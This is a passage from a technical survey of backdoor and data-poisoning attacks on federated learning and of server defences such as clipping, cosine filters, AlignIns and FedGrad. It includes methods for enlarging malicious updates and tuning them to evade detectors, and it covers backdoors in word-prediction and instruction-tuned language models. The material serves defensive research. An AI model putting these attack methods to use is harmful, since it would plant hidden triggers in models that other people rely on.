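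Norm clipping limits the length of each update, so it directly counters enlargement. According to Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that clipping, or adding a little noise, could largely stop model replacement.

### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan's group tested the attack on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.9 and trained a network of 2.7 million weights. The backdoor made the model classify green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall as birds. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, selected 100 per round and trained a network of 10 million weights. The backdoor made this model complete certain sentences with a chosen word.

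When one attacker took part in a single round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% on both tasks, and main-task accuracy did not fall. Training on poisoned data without enlarging the update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The photograph result is less general than the success rate suggests, because the group measured it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs.

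The backdoors faded as honest clients continued to train. Word backdoors with a common opening, such as "like driving", faded faster, probably because the same words appear in honest clients' data, but even a weak one worked for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, honest clients agree on large changes that overwrite the backdoor, but later their updates mostly cancel out. Honest updates are also usually smaller by then, so an attacker's enlarged update should be easier to notice.

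In the photograph task, the backdoor's success rate dropped after the attack and then rose again. The group's explanation is that the attacker had found a backdoored model close to the shared one, and that honest updates moved the shared model away from it before further training led to another solution that also contained the backdoor. A backdoor that seems to have disappeared after a few rounds may therefore return.

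They then let attackers take part whenever the server happened to select them. On photographs, 1% of clients using model replacement did as well as 20% using poisoned data alone. On word prediction, 0.01% of clients, or about eight users, reached an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives different figures for how many would be needed with poisoned data alone, with 400 clients (about 0.5%) in its introduction and 2.5% in its results section.

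The word-prediction attackers computed the loss only on the last word of the trigger sentence, so the client learned the backdoor and almost nothing else. The formula above for mixing ordinary and triggered examples doesn't apply to this attack, because the update has no separate ordinary part.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied an attacker with a narrower aim. One of ten clients tried to make the shared model classify a single chosen photograph of a sandal as a sneaker. The client trained only on that photograph with the false label and multiplied its update by ten. After the third round, the model gave the photograph the false label with high confidence but stayed accurate on other clothing.

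This attack is much easier to detect. Because the client did no ordinary training, the shared model with its update added was far less accurate on test images. The update also changed fewer weights than honest updates did, and its distances from other updates differed from the distances between honest ones. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that a server could detect the attack in every round by checking accuracy or comparing updates. A version they tuned to pass both checks escaped detection in almost all rounds. Bagdasaryan's group also tuned their attack to pass several detectors.

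The sandal attack has limited practical importance. Bagdasaryan's group argue that its enlarged training steps make the model forget quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) add in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that one misclassified input would hardly affect a service. They considered the method worth studying because an attacker could extend it to a group of inputs, as they did in their experiments.

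### Poisoned data without enlargement

A client that participates in many rounds may not need to enlarge its update. In the dilution example, the first round raises the weight by 0.15. The model hasn't yet learned the backdoor, so the triggered examples still have a large loss and the client pushes the weight in the same direction again. If nothing reversed these changes, ten such rounds would raise the weight by the full 1.5.

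Honest clients usually have no triggered examples with correct labels, so their training does not directly counteract the backdoor. It does so indirectly, because their updates change the same weights for other reasons and because triggered inputs still contain ordinary features associated with the correct label. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how strong these effects are relative to the attackers' repeated updates.

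The attacker's share of the total weight helps to explain why some results seem to conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues found mislabelled data ineffective in federated learning, even when the attacking client had about as many mislabelled examples as ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study with the same finding and attribute it to dilution. Those results hold for attackers with a small share of the weight, but recent experiments with larger shares had different outcomes.

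Zhao and colleagues trained language models with ten clients, some of which unknowingly used instruction data in which 10% of the examples contained the backdoor trigger. The attack success rate was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four. When they instead spread poisoned examples evenly over all ten clients, poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a success rate above 70%. This was half the total amount of poisoned data in the four-client case, so how poisoned data is spread among clients appears to matter as well as its amount.

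### Label flipping and backdoors in the same federation

Perifanis and Pavlidis compared a backdoor with label flipping under the same conditions. They centrally fine-tuned an image network, pretrained on a large public collection, to recognise ten kinds of sketch. Ten clients with heterogeneous data then trained only its last layer, which has 12,810 weights, for 50 rounds. All clients took part in every round, and none enlarged its update.

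The label-flipping clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The backdoor clients added the white corner pattern to 20% of their examples, chosen from sketches of things other than donuts, and labelled them as donuts. The success rate for label flipping is the share of circles that the model called donuts. For the backdoor, it is the share of non-donut sketches with the pattern that the model called donuts.

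| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Label-flipping success | Main-task accuracy | Share of all examples triggered | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
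| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

Five label-flipping clients had less effect than three did. The researchers chose the malicious clients separately for each run, and the five happened to hold a fifth of all circles, while the three held almost two thirds. Flipped circles compete with honest circles, and the model learns the more common label. Triggered sketches have no such competition, so the backdoor grew stronger with every increase in poisoned data, even when honest examples greatly outnumbered the triggered ones.

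When all circles had the wrong label, the model lost nearly a tenth of its accuracy, because circles made up a tenth of the test set. A successful backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A server that monitored only accuracy would detect the complete label-flipping attack but probably miss every backdoor in the table.

These are single runs, so small differences mean little. Backdoors were also harder to plant in this setting because the clients could not change the layers that detect shapes. The last layer had to use whatever trace of the white pattern those layers already passed on. The success rates were still rising when training stopped. Clients that can train the whole network, or train for longer, may do more damage with the same share of poisoned data.

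The experiment also tests the mixture formula. In further runs, the server used FLTrust, a robust aggregation rule. In every round, it trained on 1,000 clean sketches and measured the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own. With one backdoor client, the average similarity over the 50 rounds was 0.385 for honest clients and 0.187 for the malicious one. For a poisoned share of 0.2 and clean and trigger gradients of equal length, the formula predicts that the malicious client's similarity would fall only to about 0.37. The trigger gradient would have to be about seven times as long as the clean one to explain a fall to 0.187, assuming the trigger gradient is at right angles to the server's update.

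Such a long trigger gradient is plausible for a model that is already accurate. However, the malicious client might have scored below average even if it had been honest. The same client scored only 0.234 in the label-flipping run, where 31 of its roughly 1,200 examples had false labels. Either those few examples had very large gradients, or its ordinary data already differed from the server's. The measurements show that the backdoor can change the direction much more than the equal-length calculation suggests, but they don't isolate the size of that effect.

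FLTrust weights each update by its score and scales all updates to the same length. This reduced backdoor success from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five. It never excluded a client completely. It offered almost no protection when every client was malicious, and its good results elsewhere depended on clean data that resembled the clients' task.

### Natural and rare triggers without enlargement

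Herath's group obtained much higher success rates with natural triggers. Eight clients, two of them malicious, trained a model to recognise hair colour, and all eight took part in every round. Each malicious client had 300 faces with added sunglasses, all labelled "black hair". Under plain averaging, and without enlarging the malicious updates, the attack success rate was 77% with one network and 92% with another. For stop signs with the blue cap, the rate was 97%.

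Main-task accuracy was not a reliable sign of the attack. With the second hair-colour network, it was 87.0% under attack and 84.3% when only the six honest clients trained. Excluding the attackers also removed their ordinary data, which was useful for the main task. Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps the updates closest to the others, reduced the attack's success rates to between 52% and 79%, so even this simple attack was only partly detectable as an outlier. The group's main attack, designed to survive robust aggregation, usually did better against Multi-Krum.

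Two of eight clients hold a quarter of the total weight, so the results do not show that a few phones in a large network could insert such a backdoor with poisoned data alone.

Wang's group provide stronger evidence that a small share of malicious updates can be enough. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 200 clients, with ten in each round, and let one attacker join every tenth round, so it sent about one update in a hundred. Training on Southwest planes labelled as trucks still produced a working backdoor under plain averaging. The attack weakened when honest clients also had correctly labelled Southwest planes, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of the Southwest images. A rare input helps the attacker because few honest clients have examples that would correct the model.

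*Color Matters* (2026) compares black and white versions of mask and sunglasses triggers in the same kind of hair-colour task, keeping the placement and the amount of poisoned data fixed. Attack success differed significantly between the colours, including under robust aggregation. A detector's result on one trigger, such as a corner pattern or a pair of sunglasses, is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another, even when the poisoned share and the number of attackers are the same.

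## Measuring the length and direction of an update

Suppose a model has three weights and an honest client sends the update (3, 4, 0), of length 5. A client that takes one step of gradient ascent on the same data sends (−3, −4, 0). A backdoor client trains on the same ordinary data but must also raise the third weight to make its trigger work, so it sends (3, 4, 1.5). It can then multiply that update by ten, as in model replacement.

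| Client | Update | Length | Cosine similarity to the honest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| One-step ascent | (−3, −4, 0) | 5 | −1 |
| Backdoor | (3, 4, 1.5) | 5.22 | 0.96 |
| Backdoor, enlarged tenfold | (30, 40, 15) | 52.2 | 0.96 |

If a server rejects every update longer than 10, it removes only the enlarged backdoor, and if it rejects every update with a negative cosine similarity, it removes only the gradient-ascent update. Neither rule removes the unenlarged backdoor, because it differs from the honest update by less than honest clients with slightly different data differ from one another. The third entry reveals the backdoor in this example only because the honest update's third entry is exactly zero and each update has just three entries.

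The measurements in the table also require the server to know the honest update. In practice it has to use a substitute, such as the average of all updates, and an enlarged update distorts that average. If nine honest clients and the enlarged backdoor take part, the average is (5.7, 7.6, 1.5). The attacker's cosine similarity to it is 0.991 and an honest client's is 0.988, so the attacker looks slightly more typical than the honest clients. The server should therefore correct for length before it measures direction. Scaling all ten updates to the same length, for example, lowers the attacker's similarity to 0.966 and raises an honest client's to almost 1.

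### Length and norm clipping

A server can reject a long update or shorten it. Norm clipping shortens every update that exceeds a limit *M* and leaves the others alone:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

Clipping with *M* = 5 shrinks the enlarged backdoor update to (2.87, 3.83, 1.44). Averaged with nine honest updates, it raises the third weight by 0.14 instead of 1.5. Clipping doesn't change the update's direction, so the update still contains the backdoor. If nothing reversed the change, the attacker would need 11 rounds to do what the unclipped update did in one.

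Clipping has a similar effect on gradient ascent. An ascent update enlarged tenfold outweighs nine honest clients and moves the model by (−0.3, −0.4, 0), opposite to the honest updates. With clipping, the model moves by (2.4, 3.2, 0), which is 80% of an honest client's update.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. One attacker took part in every round. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the clipping limit and kept its updates within it.

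In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting update length to 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise to the weights. The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives its variance as 0.025, while the plot label gives its standard deviation as 0.025, which would make the noise about six times smaller.

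To replace the model in a round of 30 clients, the attacker must enlarge its update about thirtyfold. Under the limit of 3, its backdoored model can therefore differ from the shared one by only 0.1 before enlargement, while honest clients may move up to 2. Sun and colleagues also found that backdoors became weaker when attackers made up less than 1% of the clients or targeted the handwriting of more people.

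They offered no method for choosing the limit of 3, which suits only a network whose honest updates have a length of about 2. A fixed limit also becomes looser during training. If honest updates shrink from 2 to 0.2, an update of length 3 goes from 1.5 times to 15 times the honest length and still passes.

Later methods therefore set the limit relative to the median length in the round, which stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. But clipping to the median shortens up to half of all updates, likely including some from honest clients with unusual data. A moderately enlarged update can also stay under a relative limit. In the jet-engine experiment, one client multiplied its update by −2. If its original update had the median length, the result would have passed a limit of three times the median. Clipping to the median would have shortened it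 to the median length but left its direction reversed.

### Direction when data is heterogeneous

If two honest clients' updates have a cosine similarity of *c*, and one of those clients switches to a single step of gradient ascent, the similarity becomes −*c*. The gap between the honest and ascending scores is 1.8 when *c* = 0.9, but only 0.2 when heterogeneous data lowers *c* to 0.1. The unenlarged backdoor would lower the similarity from 0.9 to 0.86, or from 0.1 to 0.096, assuming that the change to the third weight is at right angles to the other client's update.

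Whether a gap of 0.2 is enough depends on how much honest scores vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off of zero separates honest and ascending clients almost perfectly at *c* = 0.9. At *c* = 0.1, the same cut-off wrongly flags 16% of honest scores and misses 16% of ascending ones. After several local steps of ascent, a client's score is only approximately −*c*.

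Comparing a client with an average helps, because the clients' individual differences partly cancel. If *n* honest updates have equal length and each pair has a cosine similarity of *c*, another honest client's similarity to their average is:

$$c \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}}$$

With 49 other clients and *c* = 0.1, this is 0.29. An ascending client would score −0.29, so the gap between honest and ascending clients grows from 0.2 to 0.58.

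When the server compares a client's update with the average, it should leave that update out of the average. With nine honest clients at *c* = 0.1 and one ascending client, the ascending client's cosine similarity is −0.22 to the average of the other nine, but 0.03 to the average of all ten because that average includes its own update.

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of all updates in its first filter and rejects any client with a negative score. That filter would miss the ascending client in this example. The paper also treats a negative score as a reliable sign of malice, but honest clients can also get negative scores when they are in a minority that disagrees with the majority, like the clients who like glasses in the earlier example.

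### Counting signs

Cosine similarity depends most on an update's largest entries. A server can instead look only at whether each entry is positive, negative or zero. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in a defence called SignGuard. For a random 10% of the model's weights, the server calculates what share of each client's entries are positive, negative and zero. It then groups clients with similar shares and trusts the largest group. A separate filter rejects updates shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times the median. The server clips the updates that pass both filters to the median length and averages them.

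The method can miss an update whose signs have all been flipped, because about half the entries of an honest update in a large network are positive. If the exact share is 50.5%, flipping every sign changes it only to 49.5%.

In SignGuard's experiments, 10 of 50 clients attacked an image network trained on CIFAR-10, with the data divided evenly and one gradient step per round. Under sign flipping, SignGuard kept 39% of the malicious gradients and only 69% of the honest ones. With cosine similarity as an added feature, it kept 10% of the malicious gradients and 76% of the honest ones. Under four other untargeted attacks, including some designed to pass distance-based tests, the original version kept none of the malicious gradients and at least 95% of the honest ones. The version with cosine similarity still rejected more than a fifth of the honest gradients under those attacks.

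The additional feature was therefore justified against sign flipping, but under the other attacks it excluded many honest contributions. Accuracy barely fell, because honest clients are largely interchangeable when the data is evenly divided. On heterogeneous data, rejecting a client may remove examples that no other client has.

### AlignIns

SignGuard counts signs without recording which weights they belong to. AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, designed for backdoors, compares signs weight by weight. A round goes as follows:

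1. The server calculates the cosine similarity ω between each update and the weights of the shared model.
2. For each weight, it finds the sign that most updates have in common.
3. For each client, it takes the 30% of weights that the client changed most and calculates the share ρ of them on which the client's sign matches the majority's.
4. It rejects clients whose ω or ρ is unusually high or low.
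5. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

For client *i*, with *w* for the model's weights, *p_j* for the majority sign at weight *j* and *T_i* for the client's *k* most changed weights, the two measures are:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, w \rangle}{\|\Delta_i\| \, \|w\|} \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\text{number of weights in } T_i \text{ where } \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{ij}) = p_j}{k}$$

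The server subtracts the median over all clients from each client's value and divides the difference by the standard deviation. It rejects a client if the result is above 1 or below −1 on either measure.

The first measure, ω, is less intuitive than a comparison with other updates, because the model's weights do not point in the direction in which honest clients train. Apart from a small effect of the update's own length, a positive ω means that the client makes the weights larger overall, and a negative ω means smaller. A backdoor can push ω either way, so the test has to look for values that are too high as well as too low. For example, if the model's weights are (1, 2, 2), the honest update (3, 4, 0) scores 0.73 and the backdoored update (3, 4, 1.5) scores 0.89. If the weights are (2, 1, −2), the same updates score 0.67 and 0.45.

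The second measure leaves out small entries because their signs are mostly noise. Suppose most honest clients lower the third weight slightly, and one honest client sends (3, 4, 0.1). Its signs match the majority's on only two of the three weights, but they match on its two largest changes. However, the backdoored update (3, 4, 1.5) also matches on its two largest changes, so the measure misses it. The measure can detect a backdoor only if the weights that carry it are among those the client changed most.

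Xu, Zhang and Hu tested AlignIns mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Four of 20 clients were malicious and had added a plus-shaped trigger to 30% or 50% of their images. The heterogeneous split used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The attack success rates below are averages over both poisoning rates and three attacks: the whole trigger, a trigger split among the attackers, and an attack designed to make backdoors last. The perfect filter is an idealised server that removes every malicious update and no honest ones.

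| Data | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, AlignIns | Attack success, perfect filter | Accuracy without attack, plain averaging | Accuracy without attack, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 61.7% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous | 53.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100, even | 97.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100, heterogeneous | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 63.3% | 59.2% |

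AlignIns kept the backdoor out about as well as the perfect filter. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in three of the settings and by four points on heterogeneous CIFAR-100, probably because in that setting it rejects honest clients whose data the model needs.

The good results on heterogeneous data do not show that the two direction measures can identify the attackers. When the group removed parts of the method, using the whole trigger and a poisoned share of 50% on CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were:

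| Parts in use | Even data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine with the model only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both measures | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both measures and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Either measure was enough to stop the backdoor when data was evenly distributed across clients. With heterogeneous data, using both still left the backdoor working on almost half of the triggered images, and clipping removed the remaining effect. Sign agreement alone did worse than plain averaging, under which the same attack succeeded 86.3% of the time. A filter can do worse than averaging if it rejects honest clients and keeps malicious ones, because this increases the attackers' share of the average.

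Xu, Zhang and Hu write that clipping improves detection, but the server clips only after it has chosen which updates to keep. Within a round, clipping can therefore limit the damage from attackers who got through, but it can't identify them. The attackers in this test did not enlarge their updates, so those updates were probably long because false labels produce long gradients. The paper measures the finished model and gives no detection or false alarm rates, so its results can't fully separate better detection from reduced damage.

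The evidence for looking at only the top 30% of the weights is also mixed. With both measures and no clipping, the attack's success rate on heterogeneous data was 47.0% for the top 30%, 77.9% for the top 50% and 61.8% for the top 70%. If small entries were the main problem, the attack should have succeeded more often at 70% than at 50%. Widening both cut-offs from 1 to 2 also raised the attack's success rate against the complete method from 1.7% to 57.5%.

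AlignIns remained effective in a larger simulation, where the server drew 20 of 100 clients per round. The attack's success rate was 0.9% on even data and 1.9% on heterogeneous data. On a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment it was 41.4%, close to the perfect filter's 41.6%. Both rates are high because there are only two possible labels, so a model without a backdoor often gives the attacker's label by mistake. AlignIns also withstood two attacks tuned to it, and against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of SignGuard's. Its theoretical guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, and it weakens as honest clients' data become less alike.

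### What changes near convergence

Che and colleagues argue that cosine similarity cannot separate attackers from honest clients once updates have shrunk near convergence. They say honest updates late in training are random noise, so their average is close to zero and has no meaningful direction. An attacker that sends similar noise has the same 50% chance of a negative score as an honest client. Xu, Zhang and Hu claim that the cosine between an update and the model's weights stays useful because it does not fall as updates get shorter.

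Shrinking alone makes no difference to cosine similarity, or to an update's length relative to the median. What matters is how much of each update the honest clients share. Let each honest update consist of a common part of length *s* and individual noise of length *e*, at right angles to the common part and to the other clients' noise. The cosine similarity between two honest clients is then:

$$c = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

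*c* is 0.9 when the common part is three times as long as the noise, and 0.1 when it is a third as long. Training shrinks the common part toward zero, but random batches still produce some noise. Che's group are therefore right that convergence can weaken a direction test in the same way as heterogeneous data.

However, their figure of 50% does not fit their filter. The filter includes each client's update in the average, so with ten equally long noise updates, every client would score about 0.32 and the filter would flag almost none of them, rather than half. Their assumption that honest updates average to zero for each client is also doubtful when honest clients' updates keep pointing in opposite directions, as in the glasses example.

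The assumption about the attacker is harder to accept, because pure noise does not implant a backdoor in a model. An effective attacker must push the model in a consistent direction, although that push may be small compared with the noise in any single round.

In the main experiment, two of the ten clients training a small network on CIFAR-10 relabelled dogs as cats. Over rounds 21 to 50, the attack success rate averaged 47.1% under plain averaging and 42.0% under Multi-Krum. In two-dimensional plots, the malicious clients' updates are separate from the honest clients' updates in round 5 but mixed in with them in round 45.

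These results show that the defence was weak late in training, but they do not establish that convergence was the cause. The network was only about 60% accurate, far below what larger networks reach on the same photographs. The malicious updates may also have come to resemble honest ones because the model had already learned the false labels. The plots preserve which updates are close together better than they preserve the angles between them, so they are weak evidence about cosine similarity. Che and colleagues reduced the success rate to 18.8% by having each client also report its loss, but a malicious client could report a false loss.

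The AlignIns claim has a sound basis, because the model's weights do not shrink to zero and so remain a usable reference. However, it matters what the server compares them with. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, calculate the cosine between the shared model and each client's whole model, not its update. If the shared model has length 100 and an update of length 5 is at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.9988, and reversing the update leaves it unchanged. For an update of length 0.5, the cosine is 0.99999, and it approaches 1 for every client as updates shrink.

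AlignIns avoids that problem by using the update alone, but a stable reference doesn't guarantee that honest and malicious clients differ when measured against it. Xu, Zhang and Hu support their claim mainly with the very low attack success rates of finished models, after 100 or 150 rounds, so the complete method seems to work late in training. They do not report how the cosines of honest and malicious clients changed from round to round, and on heterogeneous data much of the protection came from clipping.

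The sign measure should change its meaning near convergence. A server would expect attackers to agree with the majority too little early in training, but coordinated attackers may stand out late in training by agreeing too much. Suppose 16 honest clients send noise, while four attackers have the same sign as one another at every weight. If ties count as disagreement, an honest client agrees with the majority at 50% of the weights, but an attacker agrees at 77%, because the attackers' four matching signs often decide the majority.

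Neither paper measured the quantity they disagree about, but a server can track a useful part of it by calculating the cosine similarity of every pair of updates in each round and recording the median. With four malicious clients among 20, 63% of the pairs consist of two honest clients, so the median mainly reflects how similar the honest updates are. When the median approaches zero, the server should no longer treat a negative cosine similarity to the average as evidence against a client.

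## Looking at layers, classes and individual weights

A backdoor can move one weight far outside its normal range while barely changing the update's length. Suppose honest updates to the 1,663,370-weight digit network vary by about 0.001 per weight, giving them a length of 1.290. A backdoor that raises one weight by 0.05 increases the length only to 1.291, but the change to that weight is 50 times its usual variation.

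The server has no advance information about which weights to check, but the last layer is a good place to start. Each class has its own weights there, and a backdoor that makes the model predict "bird" normally changes the weights for "bird".

### How a wrong label changes the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an input into a list of features *h*. The last layer gives each class *j* a score, using the class's weights *w_j* and its bias *b_j*, a number that it adds whatever the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

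$$z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The loss, −log *p* for the labelled class, equals the log of the sum in the denominator minus that class's score. Raising the score *z_j* slightly increases the first term at the rate *p_j*. If *j* is the labelled class, it also reduces the loss at the rate 1. Writing *y_j* = 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the gradients are:

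$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = p_j - y_j \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = (p_j - y_j)\, h$$

In this example, a model with three classes gives "car" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a car whose features are (2, 0, 1). The table shows one training step at a learning rate of 1, first with the true label and then with the attacker's label, "bird".

| Class | Probability | Bias change, label "car" | Bias change, label "bird" | Weight change, label "bird" |
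|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 | (−1.90, 0, −0.95) |
| Bird | 0.025 | −0.025 | +0.975 | (1.95, 0, 0.975) |
| Truck | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | (−0.05, 0, −0.025) |

Training on the false label changes the biases for "car" and "bird" far more than training on the true label does, while the bias for "truck" changes by the same amount with either label. The bias changes always add up to zero, so a client cannot raise one class's bias without lowering others.

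When a client's first step averages over all its examples, it changes the bias of class *j* by the learning rate times (the share of examples with label *j* minus the average probability the model gives to *j*). An honest client with unusual data can therefore change a bias too. The next table shows the change to the "bird" bias for three clients at three stages of training. The untrained model gives every class a probability of one third, and the trained model gives 0.95 to the class it has learned for each input.

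| Client | Untrained model | Trained model, no backdoor yet | Trained model with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, equal numbers of each class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, 90% birds | +0.57 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Equal numbers, plus 20% triggered cars labelled "bird" | +0.13 | +0.195 | +0.01 |

The bias identifies the attacker only in the middle column. Before that, the honest client with many birds looks more suspicious than the attacker, and after the model has learned the backdoor, the attacker looks normal. The table covers only single steps, as does the mixture formula for backdoored updates.

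### Bias changes during training

*Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Bilgin, 2021) gives the clearest evidence on biases. Ten clients with heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data trained a small image network, and malicious clients labelled cars with stripes as birds. In each round, Bilgin recorded how far each client moved its weights from the model it received. With one malicious client and a poisoned share of one third, only the last layer's biases looked abnormal. Their largest change was clearly above the honest clients' at first but became normal at about round 7.

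| Malicious clients | Poisoned share of each | Abnormal biases visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1/3 | Until about round 7 |
| 2 of 10 | 1/6 | Until about round 5 |
| 5 of 10 | 1/15 | Never |

Bilgin kept the total amount of poisoned data fixed, so each malicious client's share fell as the number of malicious clients rose. The paper attributes the result in the last row to the attackers no longer being a minority. That can't explain the first round, because the number of other attackers doesn't affect a client's first update. All clients start from the same model, and the measurement compares each client only with that model. Either the smaller poisoned share or the ordinary data of the five clients must have hidden the attack in that round. In later rounds the number of attackers does matter, because with more of them the shared model learns the backdoor sooner and their updates change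 it less.

Bilgin also varied how much of a single malicious client's data was poisoned. When all of it was poisoned, the abnormal change persisted in every round. When a tenth was poisoned, the change lasted until about round 6, and when a fiftieth was poisoned, it was much smaller. At the standard learning rate, the lone attacker's backdoor barely worked even with fully poisoned data, so some of the clearest abnormal changes came from attacks that failed. At ten times that learning rate, the backdoor succeeded completely and abnormal changes appeared in most rounds. Bilgin attributes this to honest clients repeatedly eroding the backdoor and the attacker restoring it.

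The paper plots the differences but gives no detection or false alarm rates. The server had trained the model for two passes before the first round, which should have reduced the early bias changes of honest clients with unusual data. If the server started from an untrained model, honest and malicious updates would probably be harder to tell apart in the early rounds.

### Comparing the weights of each class

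The weights of a class contain more information than the biases, which are only a few numbers. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) used these weights in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* to look for label flipping, such as planes relabelled as birds. As the car example shows, relabelling lowers the weights of the original class and raises those of the new one.

The server doesn't know which class the attacker has relabelled, so it analyses each class separately. It takes the part of every update that changes the weights feeding that class's output, collects these parts over many rounds and rescales them. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most, and plots them along the top two.

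Tolpegin's group divided CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing photographs evenly among 50 clients, five of whom took part in each round. When 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, their updates formed a visibly separate cluster. At 2%, the single malicious client would have sent about 19 of the 950 plotted updates. The separation held across 190 rounds, although honest updates change during training.

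The even split makes this an easy case. If the data were split unevenly, an honest client with no planes would also change the weights for "plane" differently from the others, and might form a separate cluster. Tolpegin and colleagues did not test heterogeneous data or vary the share of relabelled examples within a malicious client. They also coloured their plots using knowledge of which clients were malicious, whereas a server would have to decide which cluster to reject without that knowledge.

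Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, summarised the same weights more compactly by adding up the changes for each class. In the car example, the sums are −2.85 for "car", +2.925 for "bird" and −0.075 for "truck". Adding works well because the features in many networks are never negative, so all weights of a class move in the same direction on a given example. For the sketch network with 12,810 weights in its last layer, this would leave ten sums and ten biases per client. (The paper's printed formula gives no bias change for classes other than the labelled one, which is a mistake, since the changes must add up to zero.)

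FedGrad calculates the cosine similarity of these sums between every pair of clients and sorts the clients into two groups. Attackers who teach the same backdoor should have similar sums, while those of honest clients with heterogeneous data should differ. A second filter scores each client by comparing its last-layer weights with the average, and flags every client whose score is above the median or 0.5, whichever is lower. FedGrad then clears some of the flagged clients based on their past results.

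The researchers tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with a quarter of clients malicious, a poisoned share of one third and moderately heterogeneous data. The attackers labelled Southwest planes as trucks.

| Parts in use | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by class sums | 68% | 35% | 76.0% |
| Comparison with the average | 95% | 36% | 48.2% |
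| Both | 100% | 43% | 3.0% |
| Both, with past results | 100% | 30% | 2.5% |

The class sums contain some information about the attack, but used alone, they missed a third of the malicious updates and flagged a third of the honest ones. The false alarms in the second row occur because the rule flags at least half of the clients in every round, even if all are honest. The complete method also rejected 30% of honest updates, although main-task accuracy stayed at 82%.

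Nguyen, Wong and colleagues varied the poisoned share on handwritten digits, and the attack success rate stayed at about 8% to 10%. They also varied the spread of data across clients on CIFAR-10, where the rate stayed at about 5% even when clients had very different data. These results are for the complete method, so they don't show how reliable the class sums alone are under the same changes.

### Fragments of a middle layer

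Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called ARIBA in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*. It examines one convolutional layer, which is made of small grids of weights called kernels. Each kernel responds to a local pattern, such as an edge. The server subtracts the average update from every client's update and treats each kernel's change as a separate fragment.

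ARIBA then measures how unusual each fragment is by its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for normal variation. If one weight usually varies by 1 and another, independently, by 0.1, a change of 1 in the first gives a distance of 1, while the same change in the second gives a distance of 10. The server marks the most distant fragments as outliers and removes the clients with the most outliers.

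ARIBA always removes as many clients as the server assumes are malicious. In tests with a pixel pattern, a natural feature such as green cars, and a fixed set of mislabelled images, five of 50 clients were malicious and the server assumed ten were. Each time, ARIBA removed all five malicious clients and five honest ones, a false alarm rate of 11%.

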